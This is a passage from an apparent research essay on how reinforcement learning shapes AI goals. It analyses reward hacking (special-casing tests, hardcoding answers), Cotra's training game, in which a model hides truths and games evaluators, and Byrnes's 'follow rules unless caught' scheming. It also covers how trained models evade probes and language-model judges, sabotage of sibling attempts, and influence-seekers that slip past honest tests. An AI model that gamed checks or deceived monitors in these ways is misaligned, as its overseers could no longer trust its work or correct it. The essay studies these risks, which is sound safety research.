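| 0.001 | 2,560 | 640,000 |

The trick earns the same reward in every row, but an agent that almost never tries it could finish a long training run with its honest habit nearly intact.

### Slack between the best possible behaviour and the trained behaviour

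Mallen and Shlegeris think a shortfall in fitness counts against a goal but doesn't rule it out, because training leaves some *slack*. Slack is the gap between the most reward an agent could earn and the reward it must earn for its current goals to survive.

Their main reason is that developers stop training long before behaviour is optimal. Even after reinforcement learning, language models don't come close to maximising reward, and much of what they do reflects the text they learned from beforehand. Many probably finish training without ever trying some kinds of reward hack that the algorithm would have reinforced. The last row of the table gives an example.

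An agent could also aim mostly at working software, the intended goal, and have a few narrow habits that, in Mallen and Shlegeris's phrase, "fill in the suboptimal cracks in behavior". In the imaginary run, a habit of returning whatever answer passes a visibly wrong test would recover up to 40 of the 205 lost rewards. A habit of special-casing whenever the agent can't make an honest repair could recover the other 165. Neither habit would have to displace the main goal. The agent would game some tests, which is a problem, but it wouldn't necessarily want reward.

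Training might even change the agent's beliefs rather than its goal. An agent that wants to do what its developers intend, but keeps losing reward for refusing to hardcode a wrong answer, might come to believe that they intend for it to hardcode. It would then earn the same rewards as an agent that wants the tests to pass. If the developers convinced both agents that they didn't want hardcoded answers, only the agent that wants to do what they intend would have a reason to stop.

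Mallen and Shlegeris roughly compare the whole process to Bayesian inference. Fitness corresponds to the evidence, and the prior covers whatever else makes a goal likely to form. If fitness multiplies the odds on seeking the verdict by ten, but wanting working software started out 20 times as likely, the intended goal is still twice as likely. A prediction should weigh both factors rather than simply pick the goal that training boosts most.

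The amount of slack can change, though. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of earlier text to matter less as reinforcement learning gets more intensive, and they expect it to get harder to reward only the intended behaviour as tasks get harder. Developers can respond by improving the grading or by changing the instructions, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. If the training instructions say to satisfy the tests even where they are wrong, an agent that writes 31 is doing as it was told, so following instructions no longer reduces its reward.

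### What the graph leaves out

A goal's fitness can change as the agent gets better at pursuing it. The toy model in *Physics of RL* divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind a separate skill level. Either kind can eventually reach perfect performance. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win because it starts out more successful or because the agent improves at it faster. A commenter on the post pointed out that the behavioural selection model left out this second factor, the *learnability* of a goal's skills. The toy model makes strong assumptions for the sake of clarity, such as that progress at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other.

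The order of events matters too. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that is penalised a few times for a particular hack early in training and never tries it again, although a subtler version would earn more reward. In the toy rule for faulty tests, three early penalties of −1 cut the chance of complying from 0.2 to about 0.07, and raise the average number of rewarded opportunities needed to reach even odds from 16 to about 45. A graph of one typical episode can't show this, because each update depends on the patterns left by earlier updates. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't help much in predicting motivations if this *path dependence* is strong. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores the same problem, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which the model's starting point shapes what training strengthens.

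A larger omission is reflection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praised the model as a summary of a basic intuition but expected reflection to be one of the main things shaping the motivations of powerful AIs. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of these motivations, and regretted not saying so more clearly. Mallen compared AIs with people, whose motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection. AIs that share memories, communicate with one another and keep learning after training might likewise develop goals that their rewards don't explain. Mallen thought that the systems of the time were mostly not coherent enough over long tasks for this to happen.

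The clarification also gave a reason to care about motives even though all the fittest ones produce the same behaviour in training. A more capable version of an agent that wants reward would have reason to look for new ways of getting it, whereas an agent that has only learned a habit of gaming certain tests is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from those it met in training.

Researchers have begun to replace these qualitative arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-authored by Shlegeris, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports experiments that check the method on several training pipelines and models. The method addresses fitness more directly than counting mismatches does, because it tracks how training affects a trait.

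Finally, the basic graph assumes that developers train a model and then deploy it, whatever it is like. In practice they test it first and change the training if they dislike the results. One possible check is an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. Accepting would raise its reward but lower its chance of influence in deployment. With such checks, reward no longer screens off influence, and seeking reward is no longer the fittest strategy. The checks ideally favour the intended goal, but they also favour any agent that can hide a different goal.

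## What happens to grading errors that are caught and errors that are missed

Developers usually correct a bad grade when they notice it. For example, an auditor who sees that the agent special-cased the tested input can change the reward, fix the test or penalise the trick. These corrections help teach a model to aim at working software, but the bad grades that nobody notices stay in the training record.

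If nobody notices the trick, the algorithm reinforces it, and the episode counts against the intended outcome. If an auditor notices in time and replaces the 1 in memory with a 0, all the candidates agree: the software doesn't work, people disapprove, the corrected verdict is a fail, the stored reward is 0, and the algorithm reinforces nothing. A deleted episode can't distinguish between the candidates either.

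An episode could favour the intended outcome over the stored reward only if reinforcement matched the outcome and not the number in memory. Correcting a grade never produces such an episode, because auditors correct it by changing that same number. This also holds when a correct repair is graded too low, as in episode 5,006, where the test was too strict. When an auditor changes that 0 to a 1, the stored reward matches the outcome, so this episode also favours neither.

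### Catching 60% of the errors

In the imaginary run, the verdict and the intended outcome differ on 300 episodes. Suppose auditors catch 60% of these and rescore them before the weights change. The intended outcome's mismatches fall from 305 to 125, and its penalty from about 1,969 bits to about 969. The penalty falls proportionally less than the mismatches because the remaining errors are rarer, so each adds more bits. Catching 90% would leave about 336 bits. Catching all 300 would leave 62 bits, from the five crashes, which equals the verdict's penalty. The intended outcome doesn't fit better than the stored reward at any catch rate.

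Once auditors start overruling the grader, its first verdict and its corrected verdict are different targets. A reviewer's first opinion can also differ from the reward.

| Target | Mismatches without audits | Mismatches with audits | Bits behind stored reward, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reward that the algorithm reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict after any correction | 5 | 5 | 62 |
| Intended outcome | 305 | 125 | 969 |
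| Approval at first look | 105 | 165 | 1,213 |
| Grader's first verdict | 5 | 185 | 1,329 |

Audits are evidence against the targets "fool the tests" and "charm a hasty reviewer". Before the audits, both fitted the record better than working software did. The only targets that still fit it better are those that take the corrections into account.

### Cotra's training game

Cotra described this problem as early as 2022, in an argument about AI takeover. In the argument, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of task, taking only the obvious precautions. Cotra illustrates how playing the training game can get more reward than honesty by imagining that the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the discovery. Complete honesty would not be the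 best strategy even if the evaluators were the brightest scholars of the age.

The *Appendices* to the essay consider a cleverer scheme in which third-graders talk to Alex while sixth-graders mark its honesty, then sixth-graders talk to it while ninth-graders mark it, and so on. After enough rounds, Alex might learn that somebody better informed is always checking, and always be honest to be safe. Cotra replies that the company will run out of better-informed people. A model that understood its training could work out who the best available evaluators were and act as if they marked every episode. It could still exploit whatever they got wrong.

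Cotra makes a similar argument about corrections. Developers who discover a flagrant grab for reward might retroactively give the episode a large negative reward, search the record for similar cases and set traps. Cotra expects Alex to learn to avoid such actions only when people might plausibly penalise them later. Alex would then aim for the final reward on record "after all rewrites and revisions are over" (the first row of the table). By the same reasoning, penalising an early, clumsy attempt to seize power would select for patience.

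Cotra's prediction was about a much more capable model. She wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, so experiments on them could provide little evidence for or against the prediction.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, restated the asymmetry in a form that doesn't require the model to care about its grade. A penalty for lying looks the same from the outside as a penalty for getting caught lying. Training therefore reinforces "follow rules" inconsistently, because some violations are rewarded, but consistently reinforces "follow rules unless we can get away with it". Byrnes expects the model to end up with the second motive, and thinks staged opportunities to misbehave wouldn't prevent this, just as buying one lousy scone makes a person better at spotting lousy scones but doesn't stop them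 from liking good ones.

Byrnes wrote mainly about future systems that learn the way brains do. The essay extends the argument to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, which Byrnes thought was not yet true in 2025. Redwood Research later broadened Cotra's category, arguing that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find other fitness-seekers plausible, though the risks differ.

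Byrnes's version depends on reinforcement being consistent. A rule with an exception for undetected violations is reinforced consistently only if the model can tell beforehand which violations will go undetected. If it guesses badly, breaking the rules brings mixed results, and plain obedience may bring more reward. How easily the model can guess depends partly on what developers do with the errors they find.

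### Rescoring, repairing and penalising

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several remedies for reward hacking on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve programming problems, and a loophole allowed it to replace the function that tested its answers. They trained the model ten times under each condition, with the data in a different order each time. With no monitoring for the hack, the model ended up hacking in every run on the standard, hard problems.

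Changing an episode's reward from 1 to 0 before the update stops the algorithm from reinforcing that instance of the trick. Under the simplest update rule, though, a reward of 0 doesn't discourage the trick either. If the agent can't make an honest repair and audits catch 60% of its special-casing, the trick still earns an average of 0.4 per attempt, while giving up earns 0. Changing the reward after the update doesn't alter the weights unless the developers retrain from an earlier version.

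Wong and colleagues dropped suspicious attempts before the update, which is similar to rescoring them. Some of their monitors were *probes*, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. Dropping the attempts that probes flagged kept the model from learning to disguise that activity, but the model still found hacks that the probes had detected poorly from the start. When language models were the judges, dropping flagged attempts brought no benefit.

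*Repairing* the grader affects every later episode, including those that nobody audits. Once the calendar test gives April 30 days, an agent that writes 31 will fail whether or not the episode is audited, so there is no pattern of audits to learn. But repairing the grader doesn't undo earlier reinforcement. Suppose an agent special-cases nine times in ten by the time the developers fix the tests. If it can also make honest repairs, which earn 1, the toy rule needs about 30 episodes on average to make them at least as likely as special-casing. If it can't, special-casing and attempting an honest repair both earn 0, so the agent continues to special-case nine times in ten.

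The experiment included a version of the environment without the loophole, which was equivalent to a perfect repair. Runs with basic penalties from a probe or judge mostly still hacked, and ended up worse at solving problems than runs without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment. Making honest success easier also helped, as only 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked when the problems were easier.

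*Penalising* the behaviour is the only one of these remedies that directly discourages the trick, but the penalty may come late. In the opening toy case, one reward of 1 raised the chance of special-casing from 0.20 to 0.27. A later penalty of −1 for the same action brings it back to about 0.21, whereas an immediate penalty would have cut it to 0.14. Cotra similarly argues that when a model experiments with tampering, the first success reinforces whatever led to it, and a later penalty may not be enough to reverse that.

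Suppose a missed trick earns a reward of 1, a caught one incurs a penalty of P, and giving up earns 0. The trick then has a higher expected reward than giving up whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1/(1 + P), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 25% for a penalty of 3. Raising the penalty therefore discourages most attempts, but those least likely to be caught still have a positive expected reward. In the experiment, weak or infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking at all. Very strong penalties caused other problems. When the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated into returning only wrong answers.

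### Misses that a model can predict

The imaginary run contains 165 tasks on which special-casing would pass and the agent can't make an honest repair. Suppose that audits catch special-casing at random 60% of the time and that the penalty is 1 point. An agent that always special-cases loses 33 points over the 165 tasks, so it would do better to give up on them. Now suppose that audits always catch special-casing on 99 of the tasks and never on the other 66. The catch rate is still 60%, but an agent that learns to tell the two groups apart can earn 66 points. The exception in Byrnes's rule gets the consistent support that the argument needs only in this second case.

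Wong and colleagues tested almost exactly this contrast. They simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which leaves no pattern to exploit. These simulated monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

Random errors were tolerable at 90% accuracy because honest attempts still earned more on average than hacks. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor lost 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 points the 90% of the time it was caught and 3.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25 points on average, after penalties for the 10% of honest attempts that the monitor flagged by mistake. Hacking would earn more than honest attempts if the monitor's accuracy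 fell below about 82%.

Real monitors have systematic blind spots, which training exposed. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate it would remain. Several language-model judges scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once the model was training against them. Byrnes had already conceded that graders that might get smarter along with the model could keep it from sliding far towards outright deception, but objected that they would still miss something.

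Better-designed monitoring did work in a second environment, where the model could earn some reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. It reduced this sycophancy to the level of models trained without the loophole. The experiment supports the asymmetry as an account of which behaviour survives correction, but it is unclear whether a model that behaves this way wants the final reward. The model was small and produced no written reasoning before answering, and a policy can drift towards whatever a monitor overlooks without representing monitors, rewards or the chance of getting caught.

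### What a correction reveals about the developers

The bit counts treat a caught error as a tie and leave out the fact that someone corrected it. All 180 corrections in the example move the reward towards what working software deserved. An observer who knew about them could hardly doubt that the developers wanted working software, so in that sense caught errors do favour the intended outcome.

The 180 corrections are evidence of what the developers want, but a model can know what its developers want without wanting it too. A reward-seeker could use them to learn what auditors look for. A model in ordinary training may not learn about the corrections at all, since the algorithm passes on only the corrected score. It would have to find out some other way, perhaps from its instructions or from documents about how its developers work.

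Corrections matter more to an agent that already wants to do as its developers intend. As Mallen and Shlegeris suggested, missed errors could change such an agent's beliefs without changing its goal, even if it started out nearly certain of what the developers wanted. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its developers want faulty tests satisfied. If they do, hard-coding always earns a reward, but if they don't, it earns one only 40% of the time, when audits miss it. Each uncorrected reward then multiplies the odds that they do by 2.5, and ten in a row would make the agent about 99% sure that the developers want hard-coding.

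One correction would disprove the belief that the developers want hard-coding, because developers who wanted it would have no reason to take the reward away. Caught errors therefore give this agent evidence about what the developers want, which a count of mismatches doesn't measure. If audits were random, the auditors would miss ten errors in a row less than once in 9,000 tries. But if they never examine one kind of faulty test, they will miss ten in a row of that kind every time, and the agent could end up sincerely mistaken about what the developers want in those cases.

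Policy-gradient training may not update odds this neatly, and Mallen and Shlegeris offer the changed belief only as a possibility. If it can happen, though, a mismatch between the intended outcome and reinforcement may count against the agent's beliefs rather than its goal of serving that outcome. Its software would still be just as broken until somebody corrected those beliefs.

### Rare errors against a strong starting disposition

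Another reply is that the missed errors may be too few to change a model that starts out strongly inclined to do honest work. Audits strengthen this reply by making rewards for cheating rarer. In the earlier toy calculation, an agent with a 1% chance of complying with a faulty test took about 67,000 episodes to reach a 50% chance. If auditors rescore 60% of its successes at complying to 0, that rises to about 168,000. If they rescore them to -1 instead, and the agent can't predict the audits, training makes it less likely to comply.

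Cotra discusses a related hope, that a model could learn moral lessons early. Adults teach children not to steal while they are easy to catch, and most of the children grow up not to steal even when they could get away with it. Likewise, a model penalized for all of its clumsy early hacks might develop an aversion to hacking. Cotra doubts that the aversion would survive large and consistent rewards for deception, or that it would form rather than some other habit that did equally well early on. Cotra also thinks the comparison with a child is wrong, because a model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That reading could also favor honesty, however, since it includes a great deal about honesty too.

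Byrnes argues that an exception for undetected violations shouldn't be hard to learn if it increases reward, even though "follow rules" is simpler without it, because game-playing systems already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. That seems right for exceptions with a visible cue, but it is often much harder to tell whether a grader will miss something than whether a ghost is blue.

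The dispute is partly about quantities, which a little work has studied. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a lower starting probability of reasoning about reward can delay the spread of that reasoning without preventing it. More varied training tasks can make up for the lower starting point, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Removing most of a model's initial tendency to seek reward might therefore make it safer only if the training tasks are not too varied.

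*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies models that went through *character training*, which tries to instil particular rules or values, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks. The models still hacked 294 times on one set of coding tasks and 428 times on another. These totals pool more than one model, so they can't show how much the character training slowed the hacking. They do show that it didn't stop the hacking when reinforcement learning rewarded the hacks outright, which is a harsher test than a few grading errors that an audit missed.

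### Checks kept out of training

All the corrections so far reach the model through its reward. Developers can also choose which version of a model to keep by running checks whose results never become rewards. Because these checks bypass the stored reward, they can favour the intended outcome in a way that no rescored episode can. For example, developers can give the model a task with a faulty test, have people inspect the work, and discard the model if it cheated. Other checks offer a reward for visible misconduct.

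Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are reward-seekers, and a held-out check exposes 60% of them and passes every other model. Then 29% of the models that pass are reward-seekers. Ten independent checks of the same quality would cut that share to about one in 9,500.

Real checks are unlikely to be so independent. Wong and colleagues tested models that had trained against one language-model judge and found that the judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, had also fallen, by between 30% and 34%, so the models that evaded the first judge largely evaded the others too. Stronger judges or better prompts might lose less accuracy.

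This is a reason to be careful about which checks go into the reward. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* proposes, in a July 2025 entry, looking for ways to improve bad behaviour without making it harder for developers to notice. Its example is an AI that a monitor catches misbehaving 5% of the time. Training directly against the monitor might remove the misbehaviour, or the AI might keep misbehaving without the developers noticing.

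Cotra saw much the same ambiguity in tests. If a model fails a safety test, and after retraining passes that test and others like it, it may have become safer or it may have learned what safety tests look like. Keeping a check out of the reward avoids this at first. But if developers rework the training every time a model fails the check, and stop when one passes, they select for whatever gets past it. After enough rounds, the errors the check misses matter in the same way as the errors the grader missed.

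## Whether anything lies closer to reinforcement than the stored reward

The stored reward matched reinforcement on all 10,000 imaginary episodes because the simplest policy-gradient rule uses the number exactly as it finds it. Working algorithms don't. They put the number through several more stages on its way to the finished model:

stored reward → return → advantage → clipped update → weight change → influence in the deployed model

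If the stored reward is a better candidate than the grader's verdict because it lies closer to the update, then anything closer still seems to be a better candidate than the stored reward.

### Three passes and a fail

The *return* on an action is the sum of the rewards from that action onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has a return equal to the stored reward. Suppose instead that the training system gives a reward of 0.5 when the code first compiles and a reward of 1 at the end. If γ is still 1, the actions up to the first compile have a return of 1.5 and the later ones have a return of 1, although they all belong to the same episode.

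The *advantage* measures how much better an attempt did than some baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model attempts the same task several times and the other attempts supply the baseline. As Lambert puts it, the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". The formula is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

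Suppose four attempts at the date bug score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and the failure has an advantage of −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73. (The sample standard deviation would give +0.5 and −1.5.) If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73, so the same stored reward of 1 would have reinforced that attempt's actions three times as strongly.

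If all four attempts score 1, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so none of the attempts is reinforced even though each received the full reward. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. *ExTra* (2026) points out that in this case only the penalty can change the weights.

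Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used one model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems to calculate that 59% of the problems would produce a unanimous group with four attempts each, and 44% with eight. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a real run with eight attempts per problem and found unanimous groups at 58.77% of training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

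If the imaginary training were rerun with GRPO, using 2,500 tasks with four attempts each and a 90% chance of passing on every attempt, all four attempts would pass on about 1,640 tasks. About 6,560 episodes would then have a stored reward of 1 but no reinforcement, compared with the 305 mismatches that counted so heavily against working software.

In some of these episodes, whether the software works even predicts reinforcement better than the stored reward does. If episode 340, with its leap-day bug, were in a unanimous group, the algorithm would reinforce nothing, even though the stored reward is 1. "Software works" would predict this correctly because the software is broken, but only by luck, since nobody noticed the bug.

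To predict the weight change, an observer now needs the rewards of the other attempts in the group as well as the stored reward.

### When the mismatches change what pays

A count of 6,560 mismatches sounds fatal, but the earlier distinction between predicting reinforcement and earning it applies here too. An agent can't choose its siblings' results. It can only try to pass or not, and these are the advantages it would get:

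| Rewards of the three siblings | Advantage if this attempt passes | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | 0 |

Passing is better in every row, so an agent that aims at the stored reward acts just as one that aims at the advantage would, and it loses no reinforcement in any of the 6,560 episodes.

This depends on rewards being all-or-nothing. Suppose a safe edit earns 1, while a risky rewrite earns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The rewrite has twice the expected reward. But while rewrites are rare, each will usually be grouped with three safe edits. If the rewrite succeeds, the group's rewards are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the rewrite's advantage is +1.73. If it fails, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and its advantage is −1.73. Its average advantage is about −1.04, so training discourages the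 rewrite, even though a reward-seeker would choose it.

The division by the standard deviation causes this. Without it, the rewrite's advantage would be +6.75 or −0.75, which averages +0.75, and training would favour the rewrite. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division for a different reason, that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. According to Bay and Yearick, when rewards are pass-or-fail and groups are large, the division makes GRPO raise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average pass rate p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement on a task that the model passes 5% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a task it passes 50% of the time. In their simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO brought the hardest quarter to a pass rate of 0.99, while the version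 without the division reached 0.88.

Group scoring could also reinforce sabotage. If four attempts are all about to pass, each will have an advantage of 0. If one attempt makes the other three fail, its advantage will be +1.73, though its own reward is still 1. An agent that wants only its own stored reward has no reason to do this. Redwood Research calls an AI that would do it a *zero-sum reward-seeker*. Most training systems presumably keep attempts apart, but the example shows that pursuing a goal closer to the update than reward can lead to different behaviour.

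### From the advantage to the released model

Algorithms often make several updates from one batch of episodes, and *clipping* limits how far those updates can go. Usually, the algorithm stops reinforcing an action once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the episode ran. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two actions with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The first action reaches its limit at 0.012. The second action's limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its reinforcement. Two actions from one episode, with the same reward and the same advantage, can therefore receive very different amounts of reinforcement.

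An answer's length also affects how strongly it is reinforced. Liu and colleagues noticed that GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). Each token in a correct answer of 100 tokens is therefore reinforced ten times as strongly as it would be in a correct answer of 1,000, and each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than it would be in a short one. They found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older clipped algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it. So the signal nearest the update can depend on a line of code that departs from the published method.

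Other rules remove episodes altogether. DAPO keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results, and discards groups in which every attempt got the same result. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes excluding a whole attempt if the probability of any one of its tokens has shifted too far, regardless of the attempt's reward.

Even the complete list of rewards and actions doesn't determine what a model learns. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training on text and one from slightly later. They trained both on the same recorded answers to arithmetic problems, with the same randomly assigned rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average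 and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since both versions received identical answers and rewards, the difference between their gains must come from the models.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping makes a policy more predictable under random rewards, even though such rewards don't favour any kind of answer. Training can therefore change behaviour consistently in a direction that no reward favoured.

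The last stage is survival, which depends on whether the developer keeps using the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning 101* recounts how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it had made the model so agreeable that it endorsed wrong answers. Whatever training had reinforced in that version lost its influence when OpenAI stopped using it.

### Three goals at the near end of the chain

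The essay *Fitness-Seekers* bases an argument about AI motives on this chain. A *fitness-seeker* is an AI that wants influence over how the deployed model behaves, or something just before such influence on the causal graph. Redwood Research describes three idealised kinds and expects real systems to be messier.

The reward-seeker discussed so far is a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*. An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward, and it need not be a whole transcript. If a coding agent writes a patch and then gets a separate reward for reviewing it honestly, the review is its own episode, so the reviewing agent gains nothing by protecting the patch's score.

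A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the return on its current action. Redwood Research describes such an action as having no allies but itself.

An *influence seeker* wants to be what shapes the deployed model's behaviour, and will give up reward for that if it has to.

When the training system gives one reward at the end, without discounting, all the returns equal the reward and the first two kinds of agent behave identically. The influence seeker behaves the same way as long as earning reward is the only way to gain influence. A model could therefore come out of such training with any of the three goals and have the same record.

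Separating reward from return requires a training setup that applies different standards to different actions. One technique, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds an overseer's approval to the return on each action. Suppose that under such a scheme the overseer scores each action when the agent takes it, and actions get no credit for what happens at later steps. At step 3 the agent could plant a file that would make a test pass at step 9. An agent that wants reward for the whole episode would plant it, but an agent that wants return on the action would do so only if the overseer was likely to approve of step 3 itself.

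This kind of training favours the return seeker because, according to Redwood Research, return screens off reward from selection. The same relation was supposed to favour the stored reward over the verdict.

Not every difference in return creates such a conflict. With ordinary discounting, for example, the choice that maximizes the next action's return is also the best one for the current action's return. Redwood Research also finds the return seeker less plausible if an action is a single token, because the model then has little room to work out which choice would increase the return. But the model might not need to work this out each time if training had already made those choices habitual.

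Clipping can separate return from influence, because returns above the limit add no further reinforcement. An agent that gambles on enormous returns therefore gives up safer ones and gets no extra reinforcement in exchange. The risky rewrite has the same problem under group scoring. Redwood Research suggests that training might then favour an agent that pursues influence directly, but also finds it quite plausible that the agent would still care about return, only up to a ceiling.

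These goals fit training about equally well, and on this view "among fitness seekers, reward seekers aren't particularly privileged".

### Offering the reward openly

The honest tests described earlier are meant to separate reward from influence. In one version, the developers give the AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container and truthfully tell it that it may do what it likes there. They then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

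An agent that seeks reward on the episode should accept the reward, while one that seeks influence should refuse it to avoid losing its place in the deployed model. An agent that wants to do what its developers intend should also refuse, at least if they have made clear that they would consider taking the reward misconduct. Accepting therefore reveals much more about an agent's goal than refusing does.

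The offer has to be credible. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.7 from ordinary work, and the developers offer 1 for visibly wrecking the project. If the agent assumes it would get 0 from a false offer, it should accept only when it thinks the offer is more than 70% likely to be real. A reward-seeker that thinks the developers are bluffing will refuse and look well behaved.

It may also be unclear what an agent's goal was in the first place. Suppose a model maximised reward on the episode throughout training, and then faces a test in which, for the first time, high reward will lead to its removal. The model might treat removal as another way of failing, and consider it irrelevant that the developers would remove it by some means other than a low reward. It would then act as an influence seeker. Its training record could not have shown beforehand whether it would pursue reward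 or influence, because the two had always gone together.

### How near is near enough

"Doing well on the episode" can mean many things, and each successive meaning in this table lies a little closer to lasting influence:

| What the agent might be aiming at | Event that separates it from the row above |
|---|---|
| A favourable judgment from the rater or grader | |
| A high number on a chip when the episode ends | A crash loses the verdict |
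| A high number that nobody later revises | An audit changes the score |
| An update that makes these actions more likely | The whole group passes, or clipping applies |
| An update that survives in the released model | The developers return to an earlier version |

If the developers undo an update and later restore it, has the agent succeeded? If they continue training from an earlier version, is that still the same agent? On nearly every ordinary episode, the answers don't affect how training changes the weights.

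One response is that the argument proves too much. If closeness of fit is a reason to expect a model to pursue a signal, it is a stronger reason to expect the model to pursue the advantage than the stored reward, and a stronger one still to expect it to pursue the weight change. The closest fit of all is "whatever training actually reinforces", which fits every episode by definition and would do so even if the rewards were assigned at random. If perfect fit were enough to make something a model's goal, every model trained by reinforcement learning would aim at its own updates, whatever its developers rewarded.

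This objection seriously weakens the argument as first stated. The third step held that only the stored reward matches reinforcement in every episode, but under GRPO it doesn't, and other quantities match better. A defender could restrict the argument to the simplest update rule, where the stored reward does fit every episode, but the argument was supposed to be about the systems that developers build.

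The argument can also be read as support for a family of goals near the update, without picking out one member. Most of the events in the table happen out of the agent's sight or after its last action, but a coding agent meets faulty tests while it works and can act on them. In the imaginary run, an agent that cared only about working software missed 205 rewards that an agent aiming at the verdict could have earned. An agent aiming at the stored reward earned every reward that an agent aiming at the advantage would have earned, even after the switch to GRPO. So training pushes against the distal goal of working software and barely distinguishes between the near ones.

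Redwood Research already uses "reward-seeker" in roughly this way. The term covers both AIs that want a high value of the reward variable and AIs that want something just before it, such as the score a reward model would assign.

The family reading is the more defensible of the two, because it relies on rewards an agent would gain or lose rather than on an exact match. It also predicts less, because members of the family that behave alike in training could behave very differently afterwards. Redwood Research expects a return-on-the-action seeker to be less likely to take over than an ordinary reward-seeker, since a takeover would be nearly impossible in a single action. It expects influence seekers to be harder to notice. Developers who had concluded that their model sought the number in memory, and who relied on an honest test to confirm it, could miss an influence seeker.

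The family could also expand to include what the developers intended. If they repaired the over-strict tests and prevented special-casing, the agent would lose no reward by pursuing working software, so by the same reasoning working software would belong to the family.

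## Contrived and time-limited goals that fit every episode as well

A goal can concern anything, however far from the weight update, and still fit every episode, as long as it agrees with the stored reward until training ends. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented colour word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and no one does.

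Suppose the time is the start of 2040. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two statements predict different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2041. No emerald has to change colour, because whether a thing is grue depends on when somebody first looks at it.

### Three goals with no mismatches

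Suppose the imaginary coding run ends in 2027. An agent could come out of it with any of these goals:

- Get a high stored reward until the start of 2040, then make as many paperclips as possible.
- Get a high stored reward on the 10,000 training tasks, and make paperclips on any other task.
- On each task, give the answer that a certain table lists for it.

The date-limited goal has the same column as the stored reward, because every episode takes place before 2040. The goal limited to training tasks also has the same column, because every episode uses a training task. An auditor can fill in the table of answers with hindsight, listing the agent's answer where the algorithm reinforced it and a different answer where it didn't. The broken code in episode 9,404 then fails to match the table, as it should.

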